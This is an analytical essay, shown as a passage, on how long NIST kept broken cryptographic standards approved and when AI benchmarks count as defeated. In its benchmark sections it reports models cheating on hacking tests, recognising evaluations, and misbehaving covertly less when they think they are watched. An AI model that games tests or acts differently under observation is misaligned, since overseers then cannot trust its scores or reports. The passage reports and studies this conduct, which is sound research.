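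There is fairly good evidence that other government aims prolonged the life of DES. For about ten years, the government offered only secret ciphers as successors, and NIST began work on a public one only after users had rejected them. AES took just under five years. If NIST had started the same process at the 1993 renewal, it might have finished in late 1998, within months of EFF's machine. This is a rough guess, because NIST depended on outside experts, and fewer were available in 1993 than when the AES process began. The evidence is also weaker on intent than on effect. Smid's "may have regarded" is the closest thing in the record to evidence that anyone held back a public successor to leave room for escrow.

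### What exporters could sell

Export rules gave the government another interest in 56-bit keys. For years it required American firms to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad to 40 bits. By September 1998, according to NIST's bulletin on EFF's machine, firms could export DES with its full 56-bit key if they promised to build or market products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. The government was using 56-bit exports to reward cooperation even though EFF, a small nonprofit, had just broken a 56-bit key.

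If an official had called 56 bits inadequate that autumn, the reward would have looked worthless. The offer was due to expire on 31 December 1998, and NIST published its much firmer warning about DES on 15 January 1999. The scheduled review of DES was also due that December, which is enough to explain this suggestive timing. NIST and the export office were both part of the Commerce Department, but neither Smid's account nor NIST's notices record either one putting pressure on the other.

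The export motive could not have lasted long. The department had already announced that financial institutions in 45 countries could receive American products with keys of any length, so the largest commercial users of DES did not depend on the 56-bit limit. In January 2000 it freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits for export, according to the rule that Leech and colleagues quote. Export policy might explain a few months of mild language in 1998, but it cannot explain why the approval ran until 2005.

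### A managed transition, or a convenient delay?

Leech and colleagues give the most favourable reading of NIST's conduct. They argue that NIST could have required every federal user to move to AES, but chose to accommodate agencies and suppliers who faced high switching costs. They infer this from the costs, and their argument is about why NIST kept Triple DES alongside AES. It extends naturally to single DES, which NIST also allowed to fade out of old systems. Such a delay saves money mainly because owners can replace equipment when it wears out instead of scrapping it early.

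Whether seven years was a reasonable time for this depends partly on which replacement one counts from. At a later workshop that the study cites, Bob Blakley of Citigroup estimated that replacing a widely used cryptographic system takes at least three years if a well-tested replacement is ready. Three years from the approval of AES is November 2004, so the withdrawal in May 2005 looks prompt. Three years from October 1999, when NIST made Triple DES its preferred algorithm, is October 2002, so the withdrawal was two and a half years late. The second count seems fairer, since Triple DES was the replacement that NIST told agencies to use. But Blakley's figure was a minimum, and the cash machines took much longer.

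Neither economic study shows whether the delay was worth it. Leech and Chinworth's estimate ends in 1982. Leech and colleagues put the benefit of AES to the US economy at about $250 billion by 2017, but roughly half of this comes from health care, where they scaled up the answers of 13 organisations that employed under half a percent of the sector's workers. They acknowledge that slow adoption delayed these benefits, so if the true figure is even a small fraction of $250 billion, slow adoption was expensive too. Neither estimate includes a price for the risk of leaving data under single DES after 1998, which would have to be compared with the savings on equipment.

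What NIST did after DES was broken fits badly with the less favourable explanation, that delay suited a government that wanted to be able to read encrypted messages. The administration did say openly that it worried about encryption it could not unlock, and it backed key recovery to protect law enforcement and national security. But in January 1999 NIST told all federal agencies to put Triple DES in their new systems, which a government trying to keep traffic readable would be unlikely to do. Smid also reports that the NSA did not object to the AES project when NIST asked. He was defending his own programme, but NIST's published decisions agree with his account.

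The unfavourable reading is stronger for the decade before 1998, when the pursuit of controllable ciphers probably delayed NIST by several years in finding a public successor. The managed transition better explains the period after 1999, but it does not account for the lack of an end date, which such transitions normally have. NIST set no date in 1999 or when AES arrived, and users were still asking it for a timetable in the 2004 consultation.

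## Did other broken cryptographic standards keep their approval as long?

After researchers showed in practice that Triple DES was unsafe, it kept its approval for about as long as DES had after a similar demonstration. SHA-1, a standard for checking that nobody has altered a message, will have kept some form of approval for about 25 years by the time NIST retires it. By contrast, the designers of the HAWK signature scheme gave it up the day after an attack on it appeared.

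With DES and two other schemes, these make six cases. The schemes differ in how widely they were used and how badly they were broken, and both differences might explain the delays. It is harder to say when the other schemes were broken than when DES was, because cryptographers often find a theoretical weakness years before anyone can exploit it.

### A hash function retired one use at a time

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 160 bits long for SHA-1. Even a slight change to the message gives a very different hash. Digital signatures rely on this because the signer signs the hash, not the whole message. If someone can find two messages with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on one will also be valid for the other.

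NIST made SHA-1 a federal standard in 1995. Ten years later, according to NIST's plan for retiring the function, researchers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance. The attack was theoretical, but NIST acted fairly quickly. In March 2006 it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures "as soon as practical" and to use the newer SHA-2 family for all signatures after 2010 (NIST, 2022). Agencies could still use SHA-1 to authenticate messages with a secret key, derive keys and generate random numbers, since collisions do not threaten those uses in the same way.

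NIST did not keep to the 2010 deadline. In 2011 it only deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures, and in 2013 it disallowed that use, with limited exceptions, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). In August 2015 NIST repeated, word for word, its 2012 advice that agencies "should stop using" SHA-1 for signatures, which may mean that some agencies had not stopped.

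Even with the slip, NIST ended approval for signatures, the use that the attack threatened most, about four years before the first real collision made the attack practical in 2017. It had kept that approval for about eight years after the 2005 paper. NIST did better here than with DES, which it restricted only after EFF had found a key.

In December 2022 NIST announced that it would phase out the remaining uses of SHA-1 by the end of 2030, because attacks on those uses had become more severe too. That deadline is about 25 years after the first attack and more than 13 after the first collision. According to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022), 2,272 software libraries that NIST's programme had accredited since January 2018 still supported SHA-1. Chris Celi, a computer scientist at NIST, said that companies had eight years to submit products without it. NIST requires companies to revalidate their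 products every five years, so every vendor has at least one ordinary renewal in which to make the change. NIST also has to publish a revised standard that leaves SHA-1 out. When NIST updated its announcement in April 2026, it still listed that revision as a plan.

The 25-year figure is accurate but easy to misread. NIST had a replacement ready before the attack, warned users within about a year, and removed the most dangerous use first. SHA-1 stayed approved longest for uses where it remained adequate for much of that time.

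### The replacement for DES, replaced

Triple DES, officially called TDEA, fixed DES's short key but kept its 64-bit blocks. With blocks this small, if a user encrypts too much data with the same set of keys, the output starts to reveal information about the contents. NIST knew this when it developed AES. Its *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) gives this weakness as the reason AES had to use 128-bit blocks.

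For years NIST managed the weakness by limiting how much data a user could encrypt with one key. In 2012 it set the limit for the strongest version of Triple DES at 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes. Then Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent, of the French research institute Inria, demonstrated practical attacks on several common internet protocols, including the one that secures websites. The payment-card industry's standards council, PCI SSC, cites the vulnerability by a catalogue number from 2016.

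NIST responded in July 2017. It called the problem a serious vulnerability, urged all users to move to AES as soon as possible, and said it was drafting a timetable with an end date. That November it cut the limit to 2^20 blocks per set of keys, or about 8 megabytes, roughly the size of one large photograph. It also barred the weaker version, in which two of the three keys are the same. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2017), in *Guidance on TDEA Block Ciphers*, defended restrictions of this kind by comparing ciphers to padlocks, saying that one good enough for a gym locker should not secure Fort Knox. That is sensible, but probably few modern systems can work conveniently within 8 megabytes, so the new limit came close to a withdrawal for anyone who followed it.

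The formal withdrawal took six more years. In 2019 NIST announced that it would allow encryption with Triple DES only until the end of 2023, and it withdrew the specification on 1 January 2024, according to NIST (2023). Agencies may still use Triple DES to decrypt data they already hold. NIST was to move products validated under its newest security requirements to a historical list, but atsec (2023), a company that publishes a newsletter on validation rules, reported that products validated under the previous requirements would stay off it. A buyer could therefore find Triple DES encryption in a currently listed product after the withdrawal.

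NIST withdrew Triple DES a little over seven years after the 2016 demonstration, close to the six years and ten months it took for single DES. The circumstances were in some ways much better this time. AES had been available for 15 years when the demonstration appeared, and NIST set an end date more than four years ahead, which it never did for single DES. The end date presumably helped users plan, but it did not shorten the process.

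Triple DES again had a large installed base. TechTarget's *What is Triple DES and why is it disallowed?* describes it as widely used across many industries and network protocols. Cash machine owners had paid to move from DES to Triple DES only in the 2000s, and now they had to pay to change again.

### A generator that might have had a trapdoor

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so computers use a generator to produce numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the cipher is. In 2006 NIST published guidance that approved four generators. The NSA had contributed two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, and had also supplied the recommended values of two constants in Dual_EC_DRBG. Whoever chose those constants could have built in a trapdoor, a secret way to predict the output.

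NIST learned of this possibility in 2005, a year before it published the guidance. The researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson made it widely known, and in 2007 Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers, and so had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

Nothing changed for six years, until news reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It dropped the generator from a draft revision in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and published the final revision in June 2015.

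NIST then asked outsiders what had gone wrong, which it had not done after DES. Its advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, convened seven experts, who reported separately because federal law did not let them write a joint report. The committee published their assessments with its own recommendations in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The bluntest assessment came from Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, who concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment" and deferred to the NSA. At the time, NIST employed nobody with expertise in the relevant mathematics. A NIST staff member told the panel that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

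John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the guidance, gave a similar account the next year. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, listed four problems:

- NIST relied on the NSA for expertise that it lacked.
- The editing committee ignored or minimised criticism from outside.
- The generator had a champion on the committee, which also wanted existing products to comply with the new standard.
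- NIST kept poor records.

The third problem is that even a small installed base made the generator awkward to fix before the guidance existed. NIST told the panel that it had not changed the generator more because the Defense Department already used the original version, and Felten added that some companies had built products from an earlier draft. As a compromise, NIST let users generate their own safe constants, but it required any product seeking validation to include the NSA's values too. Kelsey said that nobody seems to have used the safe option.

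Among the experts, Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed the allegations. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves. NIST promised to hire more cryptographers, name NSA co-authors and answer public comments in public. Kelsey thought such changes would mostly not be enough without a change of culture.

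How long Dual_EC_DRBG kept its approval after it was broken depends on when it counts as broken. A random-number generator is useful only if users can trust that nobody can predict it, and since 2007 anyone could see that they had no grounds for that trust. Counted from then, the lag was about eight years. Counted from the 2013 press reports, it was 21 months. The mathematics hadn't changed between those dates, but people now had a reason to suspect the NSA's motives. With SHA-1, NIST had acted within about a year on an attack that nobody could yet carry out. One likely reason for the difference is that doubting Dual_EC_DRBG, unlike doubting SHA-1, meant accusing a partner agency.

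### Two candidates without users

The two fast cases come from NIST's open contests, like the one for AES, to find schemes that would resist quantum computers. Researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for exchanging keys, in 2022. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the break was complete and took an hour on a laptop. NIST had never approved SIKE, so it had no approval to withdraw. It standardised another scheme, ML-KEM, and chose a second, HQC, as reported in its *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*.

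HAWK was a candidate for a NIST digital signature standard. NIST advanced it and eight others to the third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). NIST liked its performance but encouraged more work on its security assumptions. On 28 July, Anthropic, an AI company, published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, working with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

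HAWK's withdrawal was less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, which gave them at least four weeks to check it. Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026) counts about 17 hours between the public post and the withdrawal, and rightly warns against treating this as the time needed to evaluate the result. It was also the submission team, rather than NIST, that withdrew HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) found HAWK still on NIST's list of candidates on 29 July, and NIST's current list, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, records that the team withdrew it.

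A few weeks earlier, on 25 June, another group had published an attack on HAWK that it conjectured to be much more damaging. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes trying to implement it with the help of AI models and finding, after ten days, that one of its assumptions failed. If HAWK had been a standard with millions of users, withdrawing it on 26 June would have been an expensive mistake, so some delay between a claimed break and an official response is useful.

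The real attack was also mild compared with what happened to DES. Anthropic estimated that it reduced the work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, but the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the security. It would also have removed much of what made HAWK attractive, and the designers had no customers who would have preferred a clumsier HAWK to none. (Anthropic mentions in the same post that it had improved attacks on SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten. SHA-1 stays approved for its remaining uses.)

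### What goes with a long delay

| Scheme | Public defeat | First official warning | Restriction | Withdrawal | Installed base | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | July 1998 | January 1999 | October 1999 | May 2005 | Large: banks, cash machines, agencies | Triple DES, then AES |
| SHA-1 | 2005 on paper, 2017 in practice | March 2006 | 2011 to 2013, for signatures | Due by end of 2030 | Large: 2,272 accredited libraries | SHA-2, then SHA-3 |
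| Triple DES | Weakness known by 2001, shown in practice in 2016 | July 2017 | 2012, much tighter in November 2017 | January 2024 | Large: payments, internet protocols | AES |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Doubts in 2007, press reports in 2013 | September 2013 | None | June 2015 | Small: over 50 validated products, few of which may have relied on it | Three other approved generators |
| SIKE | 2022 | Never approved | Never approved | Never approved | None | ML-KEM, then HQC |
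| HAWK | 28 July 2026 | Never approved | Never approved | 29 July 2026, by its designers | None | Eight other candidates |

Installed base is the explanation that fits the table best. The three widely used schemes each kept some approval for more than six years after a practical break, while the two schemes without users disappeared without any official process. The delay seems to come at the last step, when approval is removed. NIST warned users about DES, SHA-1 and Triple DES within roughly a year of the public evidence, but then took years to remove the approval. That makes sense, because a warning doesn't burden users until they act on it. NIST staff told the 2014 panel that a standard can remain in systems for a long time even after it is retired.

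Users had an alternative in every case, so the lack of a successor cannot explain the long delays. SHA-2 existed before anyone attacked SHA-1, and the document that specified Dual_EC_DRBG also specified three alternatives. The table therefore contains no example of what NIST does when a scheme breaks and nothing can replace it. The renewals of DES in 1988 and 1993 suggest that NIST would wait, though nobody had publicly broken DES by then.

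Severity explains the speed of withdrawal even less well. HAWK lost part of its strength and was withdrawn within a day, while DES stayed approved for almost seven years after EFF recovered a key. Severity does seem to influence how a standard is restricted. NIST barred SHA-1 first from the uses that collisions threatened, and limited Triple DES to the amount of data it could safely encrypt.

These six cases are weak evidence that a large installed base delays withdrawal. If installed base had no effect, the three most widely used schemes would still be the three slowest to lose approval one time in twenty. That would be mild evidence of an effect if the cases had been drawn at random, but they are famous cases with known outcomes, and a case usually becomes famous because something about it was unusual. A standard that NIST retired promptly and without fuss would be much less likely to appear.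 The cases also aren't independent, since Triple DES is built from DES and had many of the same users, and NIST was involved in all six.

The ranking also depends on which dates are used. If Dual_EC_DRBG is counted as broken from 2007, its lag was longer than that of DES, even though its installed base was far smaller, so the ranking no longer holds. In that case, an organisation's reluctance to question a partner may delay a withdrawal as much as the cost of new equipment does.

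The biggest problem with comparing DES to SIKE and HAWK is that those two had neither official approval nor users. Their designers could withdraw them without a comment period, a transition plan or an admission that NIST had been wrong, so DES might have kept its approval longer more because standards take work to cancel than because so many people used it. Separating the two explanations would require an approved standard that hardly anyone used and that researchers broke outright. Dual_EC_DRBG comes closest, and NIST took 21 months to formally remove it after telling everyone to stop using it.

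## When does an AI benchmark count as defeated?

Most AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the recovered key that proved DES was breakable. They can fail in at least six ways: the best models all get about the same score (saturation), the questions leak into training data, the grading is wrong, a model scores well by using a shortcut, the score reflects general ability instead of safety, or a model recognises that it is being tested. Each failure takes different evidence to show, and only saturation has anything like an agreed formula.

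### Leaked questions, wrong answers and shortcuts

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites two attempts from 2024. Balloccu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had encountered about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Deng and colleagues left gaps in real test questions, which GPT-4 and Claude filled with suspicious accuracy. This is good evidence that the models had seen the questions, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result, which is what someone relying on the scores needs to know.

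Wrong answers in the marking key are easier to demonstrate. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed and in 6.49% of questions overall, as San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, report. If each error costs a mark, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have memorised some of the wrong answers. (OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, found leaked material and faulty grading in the same benchmark.)

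A benchmark's scoring rule can also be flawed, even when every answer in the key is right. R-Judge shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that five scored lower than this, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. Statisticians already knew that F1 behaves this way, and the flaw has presumably existed for as long as R-Judge has used F1, so it is odd to say that anything defeated the benchmark in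 2026.

Models can also get marks without doing the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. That doesn't mean every attempt involved cheating, but nobody can rely on a score from these tests without checking how the model earned it. Hacking scores are especially hard to interpret because finding the shortcut may itself take some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

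### Scores that measure something else

A safety benchmark can have correct answers, sound grading and no leaks, and still not measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of a few dozen chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general ability. It then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general ability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

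These figures are so high that ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hard to tell apart from ordinary ability tests. The general score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ability tests, so a typical ability test would have a correlation of about 84% with it (the square root of 0.71). A developer could therefore report progress on both benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by "safetywashing". But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back whatever answer the user prefers, the correlation was minus 67%, so more able models tended to do worse.

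Later work on newer models supports the main finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Results on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with results on ability tests than with one another, though the correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The patterns held among models released before October 2024 and among later ones.

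The clearest example is BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy followed reasoning tests more closely than it followed other bias tests. The exceptions were tests of refusal and of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Those two measure different things, and models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

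Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove bad design, because a property such as bias may have several unrelated parts. That is fair, but it doesn't help a buyer who sees one number labelled "bias".

The last kind of failure cannot be detected from the score. If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave well only in the test, or hide an ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

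This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. There is some evidence that they act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and introducing the thought that it was being tested reduced that misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the ability to recognise tests on 37 open models, so it is not confined to the largest companies' models. It also found that benchmarks for this ability measure different and only partly related things, so a single figure for how well models recognise tests would be misleading too.

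### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. They measure this by comparing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone could produce.

Any test has a limited number of questions, so a model's score on it is only an estimate. The standard error measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. For a score s, written as a fraction, it is

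SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

where n_eff is the effective number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the real number, n_eff = √n. If the best model scores s₁ and the fifth scores s₅, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

The next step divides the gap by its standard error, and the last one turns the result into an index between 0 and 1:

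R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. In the study, saturation is very low if S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 10,000 questions, which has an effective size of 100. The standard error of the gap is √(0.0475/100 + 0.0651/100), or about 0.034. R is then 0.02/0.034, about 0.60, and S is about 0.70, at the edge of high saturation.

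The square root matters a lot. A statistician would normally use all 10,000 questions, which gives an R of about 6 and an S of practically zero, so by that standard the two models clearly differ and the benchmark works well. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the number because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise look unsaturated however tightly the top scores cluster. This is a reasonable way to compare benchmarks of very different sizes, but the labels depend on this choice. When they switched to the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

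The index also omits half of the definition, because it has no term for how close the top scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, whose maintainers update it regularly to avoid contamination, gets an S of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. The study calls this stagnation. The benchmark may become useful again if a new kind of model pulls ahead, whereas a cipher whose key is too short stays insecure.

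### Half of sixty benchmarks

The study applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults. Twenty-nine benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The study's sample scores come from 2025 models, so more of the 60 have probably saturated since.

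When all the recorded properties were analyzed together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones less. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the formula. Scores of 95% and 93% give an S of 0.70 on a test of 10,000 questions but 0.92 on a test of 500, so a larger test looks less saturated even when the models' scores are identical. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but this can't be counted as a finding from the study's data.

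The study found no benefit from hiding a benchmark's questions, even though a model can't memorise questions it has never seen. It advises developers not to rely on private test sets alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show a lower saturation rate by the usual statistical standard, however well secrecy works. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a result that good would have happened by luck about one time in 15. The advice may still be right, because a private test can saturate when models become good at the task.

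How common saturation appears also depends on which models a study compares. Desai and colleagues measured the gap between the best model and the middle one on each of 56 benchmarks, and excluded only four as saturated. Their 53 models included some very small ones, so a wide gap was easy to find.

Neither figure measures the saturation rate of safety benchmarks as they are used at the frontier. Most of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied test knowledge, reasoning or coding. TruthfulQA, one of the few related to safety, was only moderately saturated, at 0.55. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, so there are many more to examine.

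### Two meanings of a perfect score

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and every strong model gets nearly full marks, the models may have mastered the task. For a test of harmful behaviour, that is the aim. A brake test that nearly every new car passes no longer ranks the good cars, but it is still worth keeping because it catches the occasional bad one.

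A perfect score can mean that a model is safe or that the test is too easy. A model may refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still comply with the same request in disguise. If the top five models all score 100%, the saturation index S is 1 in either case. Finding out which is true requires a harder test.

The right score is also harder to determine. Unlike the answer to a maths problem, whether a reply is harmful is a judgment, and most safety benchmarks leave it to another AI model with a set of instructions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on five safety benchmarks, pairing each benchmark's questions with every benchmark's scorer. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer rated 97.4% of replies to its questions unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of the same replies unsafe. The high score came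 mostly from the scorer, which treated almost any answer as a bad one.

Overall, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the questions, though the paper calls this finding suggestive because it tested only 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every method, but one mid-ranked model, built for finance, moved across nine places. A buyer comparing two mid-ranked models could therefore find either one safer, depending on the benchmark.

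Dangerous-capability tests are most useful when models fail them. If a model can't manage a simple hacking task, it probably can't attack a real company, and the tester can stop there. Once a model gets full marks, the tester can't make that argument. According to The Decoder (2026), every current frontier model had fully solved AISI's basic hacking tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks can no longer rule anything out for such models.

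A full score doesn't prove the danger either. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. In spring 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the ranges it then used, one in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, as AISI notes, so success there is weak evidence that the model could break into a well-defended network.

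*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, has the same gap. OpenAI's model scored 100% in two categories of individual challenges and 52% in a third, evasion, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. Hardened targets matter most for deciding how to rate a model's hacking ability. One of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical", the level above "High", is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The two perfect scores can't show whether a model has reached that level.

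The consequences of missing a defeat also differ between the two kinds of test. If people keep trusting an easy refusal test, they will think models are safer than they are. If they keep using a dangerous-capability test after models have reached the ceiling, they won't be able to tell a slightly dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one, because both will score 100%.

### Putting a date on the defeat

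Recovering one key was enough to show that DES was defeated, but a single leaked question or wrong answer is weak evidence about the rest of a benchmark. Showing that a benchmark is defeated takes more evidence, and the kind of failure determines what date of defeat that evidence can support.

| Failure | Evidence that would show it | Date it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Top scores too close to separate | Depends on the formula and on which models count |
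| Contamination | Signs that a model already knows the questions | Discovery, perhaps long after the leak |
| Faulty grading | An audit of the answers or the scoring rule | The audit, though the fault may be as old as the test |
| Shortcuts | Records of how a model earned its marks | The first published case, for that model |
| Tracking general ability | Comparison with ability tests across many models | The study, though the fault may be as old as the test |
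| Recognising the test | Different behaviour in tests and in real use | No single date, since it varies by model |

Cryptography has a milder version of this problem. SHA-1 was broken in theory in 2005 and in practice in 2017, but cryptographers agreed on what each date meant. People often don't agree on what counts as defeating a benchmark, and San Joaquin and colleagues, who propose criteria for retiring benchmarks, deliberately set no thresholds. A maintainer who wants to keep a benchmark in use can therefore choose a definition under which it still works, even if a rival promoting a new benchmark chooses one under which it has failed.

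Dangerous-capability tests come closest to the clarity of a recovered key. One complete run, with records showing that the model didn't cheat, proves that the model can do the task. From the date of that run, it is no longer safe to assume that models of that strength will fail the task. For AISI's second range, that date falls in spring 2026, even though the model failed seven of its ten attempts and the range could still distinguish it from better models.

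For other benchmarks, the fairest date of defeat is when someone published evidence of a specific failure for a specific use, given as a range if the threshold is disputed. An endorsement lag as long as the 82 months for DES would stand out whichever starting date one chose, but a lag of six months, like the one before NIST's first warning about DES, could appear or disappear depending on the formula.

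## What has happened to AI benchmarks after they were defeated?

People have mostly kept using AI benchmarks after models defeated them. In February 2026 OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI itself had published, but Anthropic was still reporting them in June. OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation 135 days later. AISI, the UK government's testing institute, has been much quicker to say that models have beaten its tests of hacking ability. It also has an easier job, because it builds the tests, runs them and publishes the results.

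### Five hundred bug fixes

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real changes to 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a bug report and a copy of the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails until the bug is gone, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

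The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, included some problems that were impossible to solve. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and published the 500 that passed in August 2024. The benchmark tests coding, but OpenAI also had a safety use for it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tracking how well models write software on their own is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model poses severe risks.

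Outsiders reported faults within two months. In October 2024, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al.) identified 37 problems in which the bug report or the discussion below it already contained the solution. It also examined one GPT-4 system that had officially solved 112 problems (22.4%), and judged 55% of those fixes suspicious, either because the solution was in the report or because the fix was wrong or incomplete. Without these, the system's score fell to 10%.

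Brand and Denain (2025) disagreed in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. They argued that real bug reports often suggest a fix, so a model that follows the suggestion is only doing what an engineer would do. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, found 14 of them invalid, and from this estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. They rated the risk of contamination "High", since the problems come from popular public code and half of them date from 2020 or earlier. But they considered the benchmark one of the best public tests of AI coding agents.

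Liang and colleagues reported more evidence of contamination in 2025. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), they found that models could recall the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 53% of the time on problems from outside the benchmark. The gap suggests memorisation, but *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that Liang and colleagues gave no margin of error, and that the two sets of problems may differ in other ways. OpenAI chose the problems in SWE-bench Verified for being clearly written, and a clear bug report makes the right file easier to guess.

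In the summer of 2025, a careful reader could have concluded that the benchmark was probably contaminated but still worth using. The evidence was public but, unlike EFF's recovery of a DES key, it did not settle the matter.

### What OpenAI found in its own benchmark

Progress on the benchmark then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting the score, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

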